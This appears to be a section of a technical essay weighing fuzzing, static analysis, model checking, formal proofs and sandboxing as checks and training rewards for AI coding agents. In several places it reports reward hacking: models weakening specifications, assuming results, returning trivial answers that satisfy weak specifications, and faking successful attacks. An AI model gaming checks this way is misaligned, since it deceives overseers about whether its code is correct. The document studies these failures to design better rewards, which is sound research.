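### How much risk remains after a clean fuzzing run?

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has not yet found. Biologists use the number of species they have seen only once to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. For a fuzzer, the "species" can be paths through the program:

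estimated chance of a new path = paths seen exactly once / number of runs

Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 runs, of which 996 follow three common paths and the other four each follow a path seen only once. The estimated chance that the next run follows a new path is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. This is because a run removed at random has a 0.4% chance of being one of those four, the only runs whose paths don't appear among the other 999. If no run has crashed so far, a crash would also be something new, so the chance that the next input causes one should be no higher than 0.4%.

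Böhme applied this to libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimate was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the formula to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on breaking German naval codes.

The estimate can go wrong if one run reaches a lot of new code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the 100th run enters a long, unexplored part of a program. That leaves 1,021 pieces of code that only one run has reached, so the formula gives 1,021/100, or 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached at least one such piece. Three of the 100 runs did, so the estimate is 3%. In their experiments, this method's median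 error was a fifth of the original formula's.

Both calculations assume that the fuzzer keeps drawing inputs from the same distribution. Many fuzzers use earlier results to choose new inputs, which makes them more likely to find a given error as the run continues. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz developed estimators for this case in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021).

Even with better estimators, the result does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker. Suppose a fuzzer sends 10,000 random names to the insecure `read_upload`, and every one raises the missing-file error. No path has occurred exactly once, so the estimated risk is zero. That estimate is almost exactly right for the next random name, but an attacker can still send `../settings.ini`. Böhme likewise limits the guarantee to inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

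The processor time needed depends on how long the fuzzer runs. On libjpeg-turbo, it had executed 61.5% of the statements after one minute, 87.2% after an hour and 97.1% after a day. Reflection's training run made over 100 million attempts in four weeks. If all of those had been programs, fuzzing each for one minute would have kept about 2,500 processors busy for the full four weeks, and fuzzing each for an hour would have required about 150,000 processors.

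### Guiding an agent with counterexamples

A language model can search for attacks that a fuzzer would probably never generate, but it can also misjudge the results. Le and colleagues, whose attack reports helped agents repair their code, therefore use a model to write a script that attacks the program, but don't have it state what should happen. The system runs the script and records the program's behavior. A set of rules, sometimes with a second model, then decides whether the recording shows a violation. The system also discards scripts that fake a successful attack, for example by reading a secret file directly instead of getting the program to reveal it.

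Recorded behavior is easier to judge than source code. On tests with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right 88% of the time when given the recorded behavior and 61% when given only the code.

In an October 2026 experiment, Le and colleagues let GPT-5.4 mini revise its solutions to CWEval tasks using one of four kinds of feedback. Hidden tests measured the share of solutions that were both functional and secure. The table shows the change in that share, in percentage points, by the fifth round.

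| Source of feedback | Share that the feedback rated secure | Share that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with recorded behavior | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL, a static analyzer | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model that reads the code | +16.0 | No improvement |
| A model that writes attacks and the expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

With the recorded attacks, the share that passed the hidden tests rose from 61.3% to 86.6%. The gains were much smaller in real projects. On SusVibes, GPT-5.4's pass rate on the security check rose from 20.3% to 25.3%. In the training experiment described earlier, such attacks also outperformed static analysis.

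A counterexample proves that a flaw exists if the recording is genuine and the rule is correct, but finding no counterexample proves little.

### Static analysis

A static analyzer doesn't run the code, so it doesn't need an input that triggers the flaw. For `read_upload`, it could follow `name` from the web request to the `open` call and warn that an attacker controls the path. It might give the same warning for the secure version, unless its rules treat the `commonpath` check as a protection.

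*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested six analyzers on 192 known vulnerabilities in real C programs. The tools missed between 47% and 80% of them. Combining tools reduced the misses to between 30% and 69%, depending on how strictly the researchers scored a detection, but raised the share of functions flagged by about 15 percentage points. Analyzers do better on artificial bugs. Infer, one of the six tools, had found 79% of the vulnerabilities in an earlier test that used them.

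The problem seems to persist with newer tools and shorter programs. Le and colleagues found that CodeQL missed 66.4% of the vulnerable cases in CWEval and flagged 18% of the secure ones.

*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested CodeQL on 20,000 versions of C and C++ projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with the repair. The 2021 release of CodeQL gave a security warning in the relevant files for 7.1% of the vulnerable versions and 7.5% of the repaired ones. The 2026 release did so for 20.7% and 21.3%. The newer release flagged more versions but was no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code.

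Tang and colleagues counted any security warning in the changed files, so these figures do not measure how often CodeQL finds the known flaw. Some warnings may have been about other real flaws. In one version of the network program HAProxy, CodeQL warned about a possible overflow both before and after a repair, because the repair fixed something else and left that line unchanged. A reward based on such warnings could easily lead an agent to change the wrong code.

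A clean result from a typical analyzer means only that none of its rules matched the code it read. In the same study, the analyzer Semgrep had parsing errors or timeouts in 79% of the cases it examined, although every run reported success. A few analyzers are designed to be sound, meaning that they never miss a violation of the kind they check, but this usually produces more false alarms.

Most analyzers are fast enough to be used as a reward signal in training. Lipp and colleagues note that these tools can scan a large codebase in less than an hour, though Tang and colleagues found two CodeQL checks that could run for an entire 12-hour time limit.

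### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker translates a program and a rule into a logical formula, with each loop repeated up to a fixed number of times. A solver then searches for an input that breaks the rule. If it proves that none exists, the proof covers every input within the bound. In principle, it could cover all 4.6 × 10^29 names of 15 characters without running the program on each one.

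A checker with a bound of 20 would miss a flaw that appears only with a 300-character name. Some checkers can confirm that no loop repeats more times than the bound allows, which removes this limit. The checker would also need a simplified model of `realpath`, `commonpath` and the file system, and its result would be only as reliable as that model.

The formula can quickly become too large to solve. *VulnScout-C* (2026) notes that the C checkers CBMC and ESBMC have trouble with large programs and can't detect every type of vulnerability. They are therefore more practical as a reward for small, self-contained functions than for whole applications.

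### What would a proof about read_upload assume?

A machine-checked proof has no bound on the inputs it covers. A programmer writes a specification of what the code must guarantee in a formal language, and a program called a verifier checks that the code meets it. Verifiers exist for several languages, including Dafny, Rust (Verus) and Python (Nagini). Lean, which mathematicians use to check proofs, can also check proofs about programs.

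For the secure `read_upload`, the argument has three steps.

1. `realpath` returns the true location of the requested file.
2. The function continues only if `commonpath` shows that this location is inside the uploads folder.
3. `open` reads the file at that location, so the bytes come from inside the folder.

Step 3 fails if an attacker swaps in a symbolic link after the check. The proof must either assume that nobody can do this or describe every change an attacker could make. If it describes those changes, this version has no valid proof.

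Verification also relies on the assumption that no file in the uploads folder is a hard link to a file outside it. A hard link is a second name for the same file, and `realpath` does not reveal it. If `notes.txt` in the uploads folder is a hard link to the settings file, the function returns the settings even if nothing changes during the call. A verifier does not check assumptions like these, so someone has to make sure they hold on the real server.

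### Rewarding agents for proofs

A verifier's verdict covers every input, which makes it attractive as a training reward. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write both a program and its proof for a given specification. One task is to find the first position of a number in a list. The specification requires that the returned position, if it is within the list, contain the number, and that no earlier position contain the number.

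Complete proofs are rare on difficult tasks, so an all-or-nothing reward often gives the model nothing to learn from. A model can also cheat by weakening the specification or telling the verifier to assume the result. Ma and colleagues used this score instead:

score = share proved − 1 if the specification changed − 3 if the proof assumes its result + 2 if the whole proof is valid

The share is a weighted average over the separate facts that the verifier must establish. An honest attempt that proves 60% of them scores 0.6, and a complete proof scores 3. An attempt that passes the verifier by changing the specification scores at most 0, because it also loses the bonus. An attempt that assumes the result it is supposed to prove scores at most −2.

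The table shows how often the 35-billion-parameter model produced a program with a valid proof.

| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| SWE-Proof (Nagini) | 56.3% | 100% |
| HumanEval in Dafny | 67.9% | 92.4% |
| HumanEval in Nagini | 40.7% | 54.4% |
| HumanEval in Verus | 17.2% | 36.6% |

A model trained with an all-or-nothing reward reached only 71.0% on DafnyBench. Training included neither the HumanEval tasks nor Verus, so some of the skill carried over to a new language and verifier. The figures in the top two rows are somewhat optimistic because Ma and colleagues reported the model version that scored best on those same test tasks.

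SWE-Proof shows that a proof can be about something other than the code people will run. Its tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, but the model proves facts about a separate Python program that represents the required behavior. When the model also had to repair the real project, it produced a valid proof for up to 88.1% of the tasks and a patch that passed the project's tests for up to 72.5%. Böhme mentions another case, in which researchers had formally verified a cryptographic protocol but an attacker stole $31 million in 2017 through a flaw in its implementation.

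Formal verification can be fast enough to use in training. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run that called the Dafny verifier about 200,000 times. But each task needs a formal specification, which few software projects have.

### Valid proofs of weak specifications

That run also shows how a model can earn a reward for a valid proof without solving the problem. In one task, the specification required only that the answer be at least zero, and the model wrote a program that always returned 0. In another, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model's program called it. The verifier correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

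The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 53.9%. After the researchers removed tasks with weak or revealing specifications, a new run ended at 9.7%. The remaining tasks were also harder, and both rewards gave some credit for programs that compiled without a proof, so the difference doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward was unearned.

Letting the model write the specification makes the problem worse. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model that earned rewards for specifications consistent with given code learned to write trivial ones, so the researchers added a reward for stronger specifications.

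A weak specification of `read_upload` might require that the path passed to `open` start with `/srv/app/uploads/`. The path `/srv/app/uploads/../settings.ini` meets this requirement, so a verifier could certify code that leaks the settings. The rule at the start of this section is stronger, but a function that always raises `FileNotFoundError` satisfies it, because it never returns any bytes. So a useful specification must also require the function to return the files users are allowed to read.

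Logicians call a statement like this vacuously true, meaning it holds only because its condition never arises. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) cites IBM researchers who found that about 20% of the formulas in their first checks of hardware designs were trivially true, and that a trivially true formula always pointed to a real problem.

Hill found a similar problem in a program that checks files of evidence. An outside engineer replaced one evidence file with the word `null`, and the program approved false results because it had nothing left to compare. Hill then deleted the program's 112 rejection statements one at a time, and the tests still passed after 75 of the deletions. This is a single case measured by the program's own author, and the program did not use formal proof. But deleting checks can also expose a weak specification. If a verifier still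 accepts `read_upload` after someone deletes the path check, the specification does not require that protection.

### Are specifications easier to review than code?

Supporters of formal verification reply that a reviewer only has to read the specification. The rule for `read_upload` is one sentence, and it stays the same however often an agent rewrites the function. One careful review can therefore cover thousands of attempts, as long as the agent can't change the specification. The reviewer also doesn't need to understand the proof, because the verifier checks it.

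The available figures support this better for small programs than for large ones. Ma and colleagues report that the median specification is 16 lines long in DafnyBench and 117 lines in SWE-Proof. A typical SWE-Proof specification has four conditions on the inputs and eight on the results. A reviewer could easily overlook that a condition is missing from a 117-line specification, and many fixes for real bugs are shorter than that.

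Even a short specification can be hard to review, because few programmers read formal specifications fluently. To test whether specifications are easier to review than code, researchers could give reviewers specifications and programs that omit the same security requirement, then compare how often they notice the omission in each. The argument for specifications is already fairly strong for a simple prohibition such as "never return a file from outside this folder". It is weaker for rules with many exceptions, such as who may see which invoice, because the specification could become nearly as complicated as the code.

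### Enforcing the rule while the program runs

The operating system can enforce some rules even if the code is wrong. Suppose the part of the application that serves uploads runs as a separate process, inside a sandbox that contains the uploads folder but no other private files. If the insecure `read_upload` receives `../settings.ini`, it tries to open a file that does not exist in the sandbox, and fails. An attack that replaces a file with a symbolic link at the last moment fails for the same reason.

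A hard link to the settings file could still get around this arrangement, because the link is a real entry in the uploads folder. The team can prevent this by running the process under an account that has no permission to read the settings file. On Linux, permissions belong to the file itself, so they apply whichever name a program uses to open it.

Linux can also close the gap between checking the path and opening the file. Its `openat2` function can refuse any path that leads outside a chosen folder as part of the same operation that opens the file.

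These protections depend on the operating system and on correct settings, not on the quality of the agent's code. If the agent can edit the settings, it can weaken the protections by mistake. The process must also not already have the secret. If the process loaded the database password into memory when it started, another flaw could reveal the password without opening a file.

The operating system also can't enforce some rules. If all invoices are in one database that the application may read, a sandbox can't stop the application from showing Dana an invoice she isn't allowed to see. A check inside the database could, but somebody would have to specify who may see which invoices. Controlling access to files also doesn't prevent leaks through timing.

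A sandbox adds little overhead, and a developer could also use it in training by lowering the reward whenever a test makes the program attempt a forbidden read. That reward would still depend on which inputs the tests send, but the sandbox's protection does not, as long as the sandbox stays in place when people use the finished application.

| Method | What a clean result establishes | What it depends on | Practical as a training reward? |
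|---|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | The rule held for the inputs that the generator produced | A correct rule and a generator that can reach the flaw | Yes, once someone has written both |
| Fuzzing with a memory-error detector | No generated input caused a crash or a detectable memory error | Inputs that reach the flaw, and a flaw that sets off the detector | For minutes per attempt, but rarely for hours |
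| Static analysis | No rule matched the code that the tool could read | Rules that cover the flaw, and a complete analysis | Usually, but missed flaws and false alarms distort the reward |
| Bounded model checking | No input within the bound breaks the rule | The bound and the model of the program's surroundings | For small functions |
| Machine-checked proof | The code meets the specification for every input | The specification, the stated assumptions and the verifier | For tasks that come with a good specification |
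| Runtime enforcement | The system blocks the forbidden action in every run | Correct settings and a sound operating system | As an extra signal, since its main value is in protecting the finished program |
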